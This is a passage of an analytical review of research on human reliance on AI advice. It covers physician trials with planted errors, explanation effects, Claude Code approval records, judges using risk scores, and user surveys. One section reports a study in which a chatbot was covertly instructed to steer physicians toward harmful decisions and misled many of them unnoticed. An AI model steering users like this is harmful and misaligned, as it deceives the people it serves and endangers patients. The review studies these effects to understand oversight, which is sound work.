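More recent evidence is mixed. In *Exploring the Role of AI in Managing Treatment Recommendations for Lymphedema*, a survey of 67 clinicians, board-certified physicians rated their trust in ChatGPT's answers 5.4 on average, compared with 6.5 among resident doctors. That suggests some discount persists among senior staff, although the survey measured trust rather than reliance. By contrast, Digital Health Insights describes a July 2026 study in which doctors tended to trust an AI over their own analysis even when they saw results that contradicted it.

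*Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (October 2026) reported on a randomized study of internal medicine faculty. The physicians rated AI consultation advice as highly as advice from human specialists, and they adopted the recommendations at nearly the same rate whichever source they believed the advice came from. Comparing this result with the 2019 paper does not necessarily show that experts lost their doubt in the meantime.

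The two results are more alike than they look, because the security professionals also treated algorithms and people equally, giving little weight to either. The physicians' equal treatment of the two sources could therefore reflect a new attitude to AI, or the same even-handedness in a profession used to asking colleagues for advice.

The tasks also differed. The security professionals predicted events whose outcomes nobody could yet know. In a consultation, the physician can examine the patient, and test results may settle the question. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that much of the research on automation bias has used such diagnostic tasks, whereas research on algorithm aversion has mostly used predictions. The type of task could therefore explain part of any difference between the two groups.

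Above all, nobody tested the same people twice. The security professionals may still discount advice as heavily as they did in 2016, and the physicians may never have discounted it at all. Even if doctors as a group did become less sceptical, this could be because younger doctors replaced older ones, without any individual changing. Equal adoption of AI and human advice also doesn't show how selective the physicians were, since they could ignore the label whether they checked every recommendation or none.

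## Trials that gave physicians fluent wrong advice, and attempts to make them check it

Several research groups have planted errors in AI advice to test whether physicians who readily adopt it also check it. Premise 4 implies that these physicians will miss well-written errors.

### Errors planted in ChatGPT's suggestions

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that measured how far physicians follow ChatGPT when it is wrong. The trial ran from June to August 2025 with 44 physicians from several institutions in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4o as well as conventional reference sources. Half got GPT-4o's suggestions unaltered, and the others got suggestions with deliberate errors in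 three of the six cases.

Three reviewers, who didn't know which group a physician belonged to, scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians averaged 84.9% with error-free suggestions and 73.3% with flawed ones. For the first-choice diagnosis alone, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%. NEJM Clinician adds that about 70% of the physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT.

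The two averages differ by 11.6 points, but the trial's main result is an adjusted difference of 14.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.3 to 19.7. The statistical adjustment is meant to remove the effect of other differences between the groups. With only 22 physicians in each group, chance could easily have placed more of the stronger ones in one of them. Because the adjustment widened the gap, the group given flawed suggestions would probably have scored slightly higher than the other if both had received the same advice.

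Both figures understate the effect of a wrong suggestion, because half of the suggestions in the flawed group were fine. If the two groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the flawed group lost an average of 23 points on each of the three altered cases, or 28 after adjustment. If physicians who never consulted ChatGPT also lost nothing, those who did lost about 33 points on each altered case, or 40 after adjustment.

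The physicians were still far from copying everything they read. By the same reasoning, those who consulted ChatGPT scored about 50% on their first-choice diagnoses in the altered cases, where copying a wrong diagnosis would usually have scored nothing.

The damage from the errors is harder to measure because the trial had no group that worked without AI. The comparison group got correct help in all six cases, so a physician who ignored every suggestion might also have scored below it. Suppose physicians working alone would have averaged 75% on the three altered cases. Of the 23 points lost, 10 would then come from not receiving correct help, and only the other 13 would be automation bias, the harm from following wrong suggestions.

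The trial's abstract gives no separate result for physicians with more than ten years' experience. Each group had 22 physicians, so such a result would be based on only a few people. Showing that the most experienced physicians did worst would take a much larger trial.

### Radiologists after ten correct suggestions

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that compared radiologists with different levels of experience. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. With each image they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were correct, so that the radiologists would trust the system. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

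The reported accuracy figures put limits on how selective the radiologists were in accepting suggestions. A radiologist who gave the correct rating had agreed with the suggestion if it was correct and rejected it if it was wrong. Those who gave an incorrect rating after a wrong suggestion had either agreed with it or chosen a different incorrect rating.

| Experience | Agreed with correct suggestions | Right despite a wrong suggestion | Agreed with wrong suggestions, at most | Selectivity, at least |
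|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 80.2% | About 0 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0.06 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 54.5% | 0.28 |

The inexperienced radiologists may have accepted wrong suggestions as often as right ones. The very experienced radiologists were clearly selective, but they were still 37 points less accurate when the suggestion was wrong. The suggestions were ratings with no supporting argument, so a wrong answer can mislead a specialist even without fluent prose.

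The radiologists in this experiment received ten correct suggestions and then some errors, which is close to the sequence in the flip. But they all saw the correct suggestions first, so the experiment can't show whether they would have been more careful without them. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging* describes a study that varied the order in which physicians saw correct and incorrect diagnostic suggestions, and the order made no difference to whether they accepted later ones. This counts against premise 2, unless nobody told the physicians which suggestions had been correct, in which case it matches what happened with students who got no feedback.

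The same review cites a finding that physicians are more likely to accept correct suggestions than to reject incorrect ones. This doesn't establish that they accept advice uncritically. The finding would hold for a physician who accepts 80% of all suggestions, right or wrong, but it would also hold for one who accepts 90% of correct suggestions and rejects 80% of incorrect ones.

### Explanations for a wrong answer

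Measuring what a fluent explanation adds requires showing people the same wrong answer with and without one. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asking 623 lay people to judge whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten and wrong about two. Everyone saw its verdict and confidence level. Some also saw a heat map of the parts of the image that had influenced the verdict, similar images with the same diagnosis, or an explanation written by a language model.

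The written explanations rarely contained made-up features, but they overstated ambiguous ones to fit the AI's diagnosis. When the AI mistook an unusual mole for a melanoma, for example, the explanation described the mole's two halves as mismatched.

| What people saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
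| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

Because there were only two possible answers, the table's accuracy gains when the AI was right and losses when it was wrong also show how much acceptance rose. A written explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 4.8 points more than a bare verdict did, and acceptance of wrong answers by 6.5 points more. Selectivity fell by about 2 points, which may be due to chance. So the explanations made people follow the AI more without making them better at spotting its errors.

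Their overall accuracy still rose, because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. Based on these figures, written explanations help lay people on average when the AI is right more than about 58% of the time.

Xu and colleagues then gave 153 primary care physicians the harder task of naming a skin condition from a photograph. Working alone, the physicians got their first diagnosis right 11.5% of the time, and the AI raised this by 21.5 points. Wrong advice barely changed their accuracy, with or without an explanation. *Nature Medicine* published the research in August 2026, and Columbia DBMI's subsequent account of it, *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, describes expertise as a firewall.

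However, physicians who are right about one case in nine have few correct answers to lose. In most of the other cases, they could have replaced their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's without changing their accuracy. They may therefore have accepted a good deal of wrong advice, even though it did them little extra harm on this task.

A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task is a little more informative. Xu and colleagues called participants deferential if they gave correct answers only when the AI was correct. The share who met this definition was an estimated 7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians. But the definition would also include a student who ignored the AI and lacked the knowledge to diagnose the two or three cases it got wrong.

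Physicians who know more about a condition can lose more accuracy by following wrong advice about it. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure. A biased AI with explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 points, and the explanations didn't help them recognise the bias. The explanations may not have caused the drop, since the biased advice might have lowered accuracy as much without them. But a physician who could use an explanation to check the advice should have noticed something wrong.

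Explanations can also improve experts' results. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on harmless lesions) of 79.9% with a plain AI and 82.7% with one that gave explanations. Thirty-four improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The rise in average accuracy is weak evidence that they used the explanations to check the AI, because following a good AI more often would produce a similar gain.

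### Patients whose recovery contradicted the AI

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) ran two online experiments in which 223 physicians saw what happened to the patient, which gave them a chance to discover any errors they had missed in the advice.

The physicians imagined treating a rare disease with a new drug. Both were fictitious, so nobody could draw on past experience. They saw 60 patients one at a time. An AI had labelled 30 as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. The physicians decided whether to treat each patient and immediately saw whether that patient recovered.

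The labels were meaningless. In Experiment 1, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, whatever their label. In Experiment 2, the drug was useless, since 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Afterwards, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each kind of patient from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the recovery rate of treated patients minus that of untreated patients.

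| Experiment | AI's label | Patients treated | Average rating | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (105 physicians) | High sensitivity | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| 1 | Low sensitivity | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| 2 (118 physicians) | High sensitivity | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| 2 | Low sensitivity | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

In Experiment 1, the physicians' own choices made the labels look accurate. They treated more of the patients labeled high-sensitivity, so about 65% of those patients would have recovered, compared with 48% of those labeled low-sensitivity. To discover the mistake, a physician had to compare only the treated patients, who recovered equally often under both labels. The average physician left 13 of the 30 fictitious low-sensitivity patients untreated, and six or seven more of them would have recovered with the drug.

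This can't explain Experiment 2, where 70% of patients with either label recovered, regardless of how many the physician treated. The average physician left 19 low-sensitivity patients untreated and would have seen about 13 of them recover without the drug. Yet physicians rated the drug moderately effective for low-sensitivity patients and more effective for high-sensitivity patients. Some may have misread the question, since ratings for high-sensitivity patients were close to 70 in both experiments, which is the percentage of treated patients who recovered. But that wouldn't explain why ratings for low-sensitivity patients were about 20 points lower, since the same percentage of them recovered when treated.

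The students who learned the correct answer after each conversation did come to rely less on a bad adviser, but their task was much easier because they could see each time whether the adviser had been right. When a patient with a high-sensitivity label fails to recover, the label may still be correct, since the drug isn't expected to work every time. The physicians therefore had to track treated and untreated patients under two labels and compare recovery rates across 60 cases. Most feedback in medicine is closer to what the physicians received.

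Vinas and colleagues consider a more favourable interpretation, that the physicians deferred sensibly under uncertainty. Physicians learn to work within tested protocols and to depart from them only for strong reasons. These physicians had no medical knowledge of the disease to check the AI's advice against, and they probably assumed that someone had already validated the system. This is a good defence of how they treated the first few patients, but a weaker one of their ratings, which they gave after seeing 60 outcomes.

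The results may also have little to do with AI. In an earlier version with internet users, the researchers found the same pattern without describing the labels as an AI's work. People may find it hard to unlearn a classification once it has shaped what they do.

### A chatbot instructed to mislead

The planted errors in these trials stayed the same however the physician reacted, but a chatbot can adapt its arguments during a conversation. Yesil (2026), in *Adversarial AI easily manipulates expert physician decisions*, describes a preprint from October 2026 in which 225 physicians from 42 countries used a chatbot to help with simulated cases in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with severe brain conditions. Depending on its instructions, the same model either kept to expert consensus or covertly steered physicians towards harmful choices. The physicians didn't know there were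 two versions.

| Outcome | Chatbot following expert consensus | Chatbot steering towards harm |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions | 2% | 49% |
| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |
| Physicians with at least one harmful decision | 21 | 190 |

Senior physicians were not clearly less likely to be misled. Of the 190 physicians who made a harmful decision with the misleading chatbot, 141 reported nothing unusual about it and only two suspected that it was systematically steering them.

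These physicians were somewhat critical of the advice. Their selectivity was about 0.34, if the correct decisions in the first column roughly measure how often they accepted good advice and the harmful decisions in the second roughly measure how often they accepted bad advice. But resisting a harmful suggestion didn't always lead them to the right decision. With the misleading chatbot, 26% of decisions were neither harmful nor correct.

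The physicians came from eight disciplines, so some may have known little about neurocritical care, which would have made the advice harder to check. The conversation may also have mattered, since the students in the chatbot experiments gave in much more often after a discussion than after a one-line hint. The physicians' chatbot had also been told to find whatever would persuade them. Accidental errors aren't designed to persuade, so the 49% figure is weak evidence of how many ordinary mistakes physicians would accept.

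Some evidence suggests that physicians don't simply copy a chatbot in ordinary care. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a real-world randomised trial in which researchers tried to distinguish the clinical notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help from those of physicians who didn't, and did hardly better than chance. They see this as strong evidence that the physicians weren't adopting the chatbot's text directly. But nobody had planted errors in the chatbot's assessments, so the trial can't show whether the physicians checked them.

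### Asking physicians to answer first

One remedy is to have physicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. Xu and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning participants to give their first answer before or after seeing the AI's output. Everyone answered twice to equalise the effort, and those who had started with the AI's output gave their second answer with it hidden.

More people deferred to the AI when they saw its diagnosis first. Among physicians, the increase was largest for those given written explanations, at 19 percentage points. Among lay people, the increase averaged 8.4 points and could have been due to chance. Xu told Columbia DBMI that the effect was visible even among physicians. He and his colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to an initial diagnosis before seeing the AI's.

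Yet the order made no detectable difference to the accuracy of people's second answers. Xu and colleagues also report that outcomes were worse when the AI was wrong and its suggestion came first. Both results could hold if seeing the AI first also helped slightly when it was right. For example, seeing it first might lead physicians to accept 8 more of every 100 wrong answers and 2 more of every 100 right ones. If the AI is right four times out of five, these effects on accuracy would cancel out. Answering first would then raise selectivity by 6 points without changing overall accuracy, which would be worthwhile wherever accepting an error does more harm than rejecting a right answer.

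The data are too imprecise to confirm this. For the physicians, the 95% confidence interval for the overall difference between the two orders runs from 9 points in one direction to 5 in the other.

Answering first gives a physician an independent view to compare with the advice, much as the careful radiologist in the opening example gets one by opening the old scan herself. But the design doesn't make physicians examine the AI's reasoning when they disagree with it. The clinicians who diagnosed ear diseases had also answered first, and some still gave up correct diagnoses. Answering first can also lead people to reject correct advice, as it did when overconfident quiz teams turned down correct suggestions.

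### A warning light for each suggestion

The group that planted errors in GPT-4o's suggestions later tested a way to make physicians check such suggestions more closely. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians again diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT, now version 5.1. This time, all of them received deliberate errors in three of the six suggestions. Half also saw two warnings. One showed ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark. The other showed an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each suggestion, based on the average judgement of three language models from different families.

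Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This result combines the three right suggestions with the three wrong ones, so it does not show whether the warnings made physicians more selective or just less inclined to follow ChatGPT.

In a trial where half of the advice is wrong, anyone who follows less of it scores higher. Suppose that a physician scores 75% alone, 95% when copying a right suggestion and 20% when copying a wrong one. She averages 57.5% if she copies everything and 75% if she ignores everything. A warning that made her ignore 43% of suggestions at random would raise her score by about 7.6 points, the same as the reported gain, even though she would be no better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones. If the adviser were right 95% of the time, the same warning would lower her score by about 7 points.

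The benchmark figure could easily work this way. It is the same for every case, so a physician can use it to judge how much to trust ChatGPT in general, but not which of the six suggestions to doubt. In the updating rule, it replaces her estimate of ChatGPT's reliability with a better one.

The traffic light does differ from case to case, so it could raise selectivity. Suppose it turns red for 80% of wrong suggestions and 10% of right ones, and a physician rejects only the suggestions marked red. She then accepts 90% of right suggestions and 20% of wrong ones, a selectivity of 0.7, without reading the case. She is using the light as another signal about whom to believe and trusting the three models behind it to judge the suggestion for her, so she will miss any error they share with ChatGPT.

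A red light can also lead to a content check, if the physician responds by going back to the patient's symptoms and test results. Researchers could find out whether physicians do this or simply obey the light by occasionally showing the wrong colour. A physician who obeys the light will reject a right suggestion marked red and accept a wrong one marked green. One who treats a red light as a prompt to check will look more closely at the right suggestion and then accept it, but she may still miss the wrong one because the green light gives her a reason not to look.

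The light could protect patients even if physicians followed it without thinking, especially in a department with too little time to check everything. But physicians would come to judge the light by its track record, as they do with any other source of advice. After a hundred accurate green lights, they might give the next one as little thought as the sceptical radiologist gave his tool once it had passed its audit.

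### Whether these physicians had doubts to lose

None of these trials shows that the physicians had ever discounted AI advice. Those in the two ChatGPT trials had completed training in how to use AI and could choose whether to consult it. The roughly 30% who didn't consult it in the first trial may have included some sceptics, or people confident in their own diagnosis.

In Experiment 1, Vinas and colleagues asked the physicians about their attitudes to AI. On average, the physicians viewed AI somewhat positively, and they rated the classification's reliability at 3.65 out of 5 even after seeing 60 patients whose outcomes contradicted it. The researchers had expected physicians with a higher opinion of AI to follow the classification more closely, but found no significant evidence of this. Physicians who thought the classification unreliable didn't detectably ignore it more than the others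 did.

This is some evidence against the idea that a poor opinion of AI protects people until the AI's good record changes their minds. If physicians with a low opinion of AI already follow its labels, they have less protection to lose than this idea implies. But the sample was small for detecting such differences, and Vinas and colleagues suggest that people may hold automatic attitudes that a questionnaire misses. Few of these physicians may have been as sceptical as the radiologist who rejects all AI advice.

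## How reliance changes in real use: usage records, interviews and surveys

Trials with planted errors usually last a single session. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, a position paper by de Jong (2026), points out that such studies can't show whether an effect persists. They would also miss a slow loss of caution. Records of everyday use cover months, and the people in them have their own work at stake.

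### Programmers who stop approving each step

Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, is an agent that can take actions such as editing files and running commands. In late 2025 and early 2026, it asked the user to approve each action by default. Users could instead turn on full auto-approval, and they could interrupt it at any time.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares new and experienced users. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions used it in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent.

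People may have turned off approvals and stopped checking because they had seen the tool do well and found approving each action tedious. Anthropic favors the explanation that they changed how they check. Someone who approves every action rarely needs to interrupt, while someone who lets the agent run has to step in when it goes wrong, so Anthropic takes the extra interruptions as a sign of active monitoring.

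The move to auto-approval could explain the whole rise in interruptions without anyone becoming more watchful. If people interrupted 1% of turns when approving each action and 21% when auto-approving, the average would rise from 5% to 9% as the auto-approved share doubled from 20% to 40%. That gap is wide, so experienced users may also have become more willing to interrupt, or may have set harder tasks, which people interrupt more often.

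Many interruptions have little to do with errors. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, people made 32% of interruptions to correct the agent or supply missing technical context, 17% because it was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because it had already helped enough. If experienced users interrupt for these reasons in similar proportions, they correct the agent or supply context in about 3% of turns.

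Above all, the records don't show whether people caught the agent's errors. Suppose two programmers each oversee 100 turns, 10 of which contain a mistake, and each interrupts 9. One stops eight mistakes and interrupts one sound turn, while the other stops one mistake and interrupts eight sound turns. Their interruption rates are identical, but the first has a selectivity of 0.79 and the second about 0.01.

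The experienced users may also have differed from the beginners from the start. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 new users always auto-approve and 800 never do. If 500 of the cautious ones stop using the tool and everyone else stays, the share of users who auto-approve rises from 20% to 40%, although nobody has changed their habits. The people who reached 750 sessions were unusual, because they must have averaged more than four sessions a day. The comparison covers accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it the following February.

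Anthropic notes that manual approval was the default, so some of the rise may come from users changing the settings to match their preference for a more independent tool as they learned what it could do.

### Gradual trust or many sudden switches

Anthropic describes the rise in auto-approval as gradual and thinks this suggests that trust builds steadily. But full auto-approval is a yes-or-no choice, so the average would also rise smoothly if each user switched suddenly at a different time. A researcher would have to plot each user's sessions separately to see which happened.

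The longest turns also provide some evidence about premise 2. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The growth stayed smooth when Anthropic released new models. If people had relied on the agent more only because it was more capable, turn length should have jumped with each release. Anthropic suggests that heavy users were also building trust and trying more ambitious tasks while the product kept improving. The longest turns have become somewhat shorter since mid-January, when the number of users was growing fast, so changes in who uses the tool can also affect these figures.

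In Anthropic's records of its own employees, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled from August to December, while the average number of times they intervened per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Employees relied on the agent more as it improved, but they may have intervened less because it made fewer mistakes, because they had stopped looking for mistakes, or both.

Businesses and developers who connect their own software to Anthropic's models appear to supervise difficult work less closely than simple work. Some form of human involvement was visible in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. This is the opposite of what one would expect if people had moved their checking to where it matters. Approving every step is less practical when there are hundreds of steps, and some customers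 may review the finished work where Anthropic can't see it. Even so, mistakes are harder to find in a finished compiler than in one line of code.

### Approving commands and rejecting plans

The approval requests that experienced users turn off may not have protected them much. Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users approve 97% of requests to carry out an individual action but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Anthropic had an interest in this comparison, since it was defending its decision to replace most of the action requests with an automated check.

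A perfect reviewer would approve 97% of the commands if 97% were safe and useful, so the approval rate doesn't prove that people approve without reading. The rejected plans don't prove careful checking either, because a programmer may reject a sound plan in favour of another approach. But they do show that the same group of users is far from passive when deciding what to build.

Anthropic also reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks. Partway through, one approval request contained a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it, so the group's false acceptance rate was 0.86. If the testers approved ordinary commands as often as real users do, their true acceptance rate was about 0.97 and their selectivity about 0.11, which is close to uncritical acceptance.

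Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. We would expect this drop if premise 3 is true, but also if people simply miss rare errors or get tired, as the luggage searchers and the engine monitors did. De Jong cites research on warning fatigue, in which people come to dismiss repeated alerts automatically, and suggests that prompts meant to make people reflect may become less effective in the same way.

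The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so a bad command couldn't destroy anything of theirs. A programmer with her own database at risk would probably check more carefully. But the researchers knew which command was wrong, which usage records can't show.

### Do experts hand over less?

Someone can have 750 sessions with a tool and still be new to the current task. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) therefore rated expertise separately in each of about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. An accountant who had never written a program could count as an expert if she knew exactly which accounting rules the new program had to enforce.

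Experts delegated more to the agent than novices did. In a typical novice session, each instruction led to about five actions by the agent, compared with 12 in a typical expert session. If experts had been discounting all of the agent's work, one would expect them to let it do less per instruction.

After adjusting for the kind of work and other differences, sessions rated intermediate or higher ended in success backed by hard evidence, such as passing tests, 28% to 33% of the time, compared with 15% for novice sessions. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 15% of expert sessions and 4% of novice sessions succeeded by the same measure.

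The way Anthropic measured expertise partly guarantees this apparent combination of reliance and useful checking. A language model read each transcript and rated the user on how precise the instructions were, what the user asked the agent to verify, and whether the user tended to correct the agent or the other way round. A specialist who accepted everything without comment would probably have been rated lower. The results therefore show that people who check and direct the agent well tend to succeed, but not that specialists generally work this way.

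The report also helps to explain the rejected plans. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. It may be sensible for many programmers to check the plan and the finished result rather than the steps in between. That works if the tests would expose a mistake made in those steps, but a command that quietly copies private data to a public website can pass every test.

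### Judges who used risk scores less over time

Reliance doesn't always grow with exposure. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied judges who received a statistical score for the risk that a person convicted of a felony would reoffend. The scores led judges to give longer sentences to defendants with higher scores and shorter sentences to those with lower ones, but the judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

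The updating rule would explain this if judges had seen the scores fail, but they rarely get clear feedback. When a high-risk defendant goes to prison, nobody learns what he would have done outside. The score may also have been right even when a low-risk defendant offends again, since a low risk isn't zero. Under the rule, a judge who learns so little should barely change his opinion, so something else probably contributed.

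One possible explanation is that judges had goals besides preventing reoffending. Young people are more likely to offend again, which raises their scores. But judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less to blame, and they systematically gave young defendants lighter sentences than the scores implied. In the journal version of their paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) describe the departures from the recommendations as suggestive of "alternative objectives".

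A judge who gives a 19-year-old a short sentence may therefore believe the score completely. A study that treated every accurate score as right advice would count his decision as a wrong rejection, and a series of such decisions would look like excessive doubt. But he has read the score and decided that it doesn't settle what sentence to give. Stevenson and Doleac think such conflicts may have led earlier researchers to overestimate how often judges make prediction errors.

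Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that the scores reduced reoffending, and they attribute this partly to judges' discretion in using them. In their simulations, if judges had followed the recommendations fully, the largest change would have been more imprisonment of defendants under 23 relative to older ones.

A researcher writing for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute interviewed 23 criminal judges and other legal officials in a state whose risk tool was meant to identify candidates for alternatives to prison. Judges routinely ignored its recommendations and called them "useless", "boring" and "a waste of time". Others didn't know that their courts were supposed to be using it. Both groups would show low reliance in sentencing records, but only the first had formed an opinion of the tool. A good audit would not change the second group's behaviour unless somebody told them the tool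 existed.

### Following advice to share the blame

People may also follow an algorithm without their opinion of it improving. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared judges' bail decisions with and without an algorithm's recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation may reduce a judge's liability for a mistake, because if the defendant commits a crime while on bail, the judge can point out that the algorithm recommended release.

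The earlier calculation shows how sharing the blame could turn rejection into acceptance. A judge who can't check the advice, and for whom accepting an error is four times as bad as rejecting a right answer, needs it to be 80% reliable before accepting it. If sharing the blame makes accepting an error half as bad for the judge, the threshold falls to 67%. A judge who thinks the algorithm is right 70% of the time would then switch from rejecting its advice to accepting it, without learning anything new about the algorithm.

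A hospital or court that promises not to punish staff for following an approved tool could also move them from discounting its advice to accepting it uncritically, even though mistakes would harm the public as much as before. Its records would look as if the staff had come to trust the tool. Usage data alone can't rule out this alternative to premise 2.

### Logistics experts who trusted a planner with known faults

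Interviews can reveal motives that usage records leave out. For *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI*, Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2025) interviewed logistics experts who had worked with an AI planning system for several years, some since its introduction. The experts were clear about its imperfections but had still come to trust it.

Years of experience thus seem to build trust even when people see errors along the way. That fits a record-based rule, since people can keep trusting an adviser with a long run of successes after some mistakes. It also fits a more careful kind of trust, in which a planner who knows that the system handles one type of route badly checks those routes and accepts the rest. To find out which kind of trust these experts had, someone would need to compare how often they changed bad plans with how often they changed good ones.

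Inconsistent behaviour and frequent attempts to improve the system both limited the logistics experts' trust by making the system harder to understand and control. In the experiment on shapes and animals, by contrast, news of an update raised people's trust. Those participants only had to judge whether the AI named pictures correctly. The logistics experts had to plan around their system every day, and an update could make what they had learned about its faults out of date. People who have learned where the old model fails may be reluctant to start again with a better one, even though someone who judges only by reputation would welcome it.

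The experts also overrode decisions they knew were correct, to protect their colleagues' well-being. Suppose the cheapest plan gives one driver a third exhausting route in a row. The plan is right by the system's measure, but a planner might change it because that measure leaves out the driver's fatigue. If a company counted such changes as errors and pressed its planners to accept more of the system's advice, it would discourage one of the checks they still made on the content of that advice.

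These are a few people's accounts of their own work at a company that kept the system for years. Planners who never learned to trust it may have left or moved to other jobs. Interviews are also a poor way to detect errors nobody noticed, because an expert can't describe the bad plans that looked good to her.

### Six months of rising use

In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German university campus three times over about six months, tracking both their use of AI and their opinion of it. There were 21 participants in the first wave, 36 in the second and 23 in the third. Some dropped out between waves and others joined, and the share of students rose from 43% to 61%, so the averages could change even if no individual did.

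| Measure | Wave 1 | Wave 2 | Wave 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI daily | 52% | 64% | 96% |
| Use AI for difficult problems | 52% | 53% | 74% |
| Rating of AI's reliability, from 1 to 8 | 4.1 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Say they can solve difficult problems alone | 90% | 86% | 73% |
| Say they can check answers to difficult problems | 86% | 91% | 68% |

People brought more of their difficult problems to the tool, while the share who felt able to verify its answers fell from 86% to 68%. This combination could be troubling, but the last row shows only what people said about their ability, and the researchers didn't test whether they checked anything. Lower confidence could mean that people were losing the skill, or that they had found out how hard it is to check a fluent answer. In groups this small, the drop could also be due to chance.

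The share of participants who reported using AI to check whether something was correct rose from 52% to 70%. If they used the same AI to produce an answer and to check it, the check would often have repeated the answer's mistakes.

Each wave also included four maths problems. In the hardest, participants had to find the most profitable plan under several constraints. In the third wave, 64% of those who answered said they had asked ChatGPT for help, and 94% of those who gave an opinion thought the solution was correct. Hümmer and colleagues give the share of solutions that were actually correct as 48% (11 of 23) in one table and 13% in another.

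Even the higher figure implies some misplaced confidence. The 94% corresponds to 15 of 16 people, and at most 11 participants had the right answer, so at least four of those 15 were wrong. On the lower figure, at least 12 were wrong. In the first wave, when fewer people consulted ChatGPT on this problem, 64% thought the solution was correct and 50% of the solutions were. Confidence therefore rose without any improvement in accuracy, but the groups were small and changed between waves, so this is only a hint of what premise 3 predicts.

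### Why stated distrust says little about reliance

The average rating of AI's reliability did not reflect the change in daily use between the second and third waves. Daily use rose from 64% to 96%, while the rating slipped from 5.0 to 4.9.

People can have good reasons to rely on a tool they don't trust. A programmer who thinks an agent's code is right only 70% of the time may say she doesn't trust it. By the earlier formula, she should still accept its code without checking whenever accepting wrong code is less than 2.3 times as bad as rejecting right code. If she runs tests that catch most mistakes, she can reasonably rely on it even more. She may also have a deadline she can't meet without it, or an employer who expects her to use it.

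Surveys usually measure people's opinions of AI in general, but in practice people decide whether to rely on a particular answer. Someone who says that AI often makes mistakes may be thinking of other people's questions, or of mistakes she remembers noticing. Neither helps her find what is wrong with an answer that looks sensible. A survey that finds widespread distrust among heavy users therefore can't establish that they are careful, because they may distrust the tool and still accept its work without checking it.

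People also override advice they trust. The logistics experts trusted their system but overrode it for their colleagues' sake, and a judge can believe a risk score and still consider it a bad reason to imprison a teenager. To learn whether stated distrust protects anyone, researchers would have to link survey answers to the same people's decisions on advice known to be right or wrong. Vinas and colleagues made a similar comparison among physicians and found that those who thought the AI's classification unreliable didn't ignore it detectably more often.

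### Invented citations in court documents

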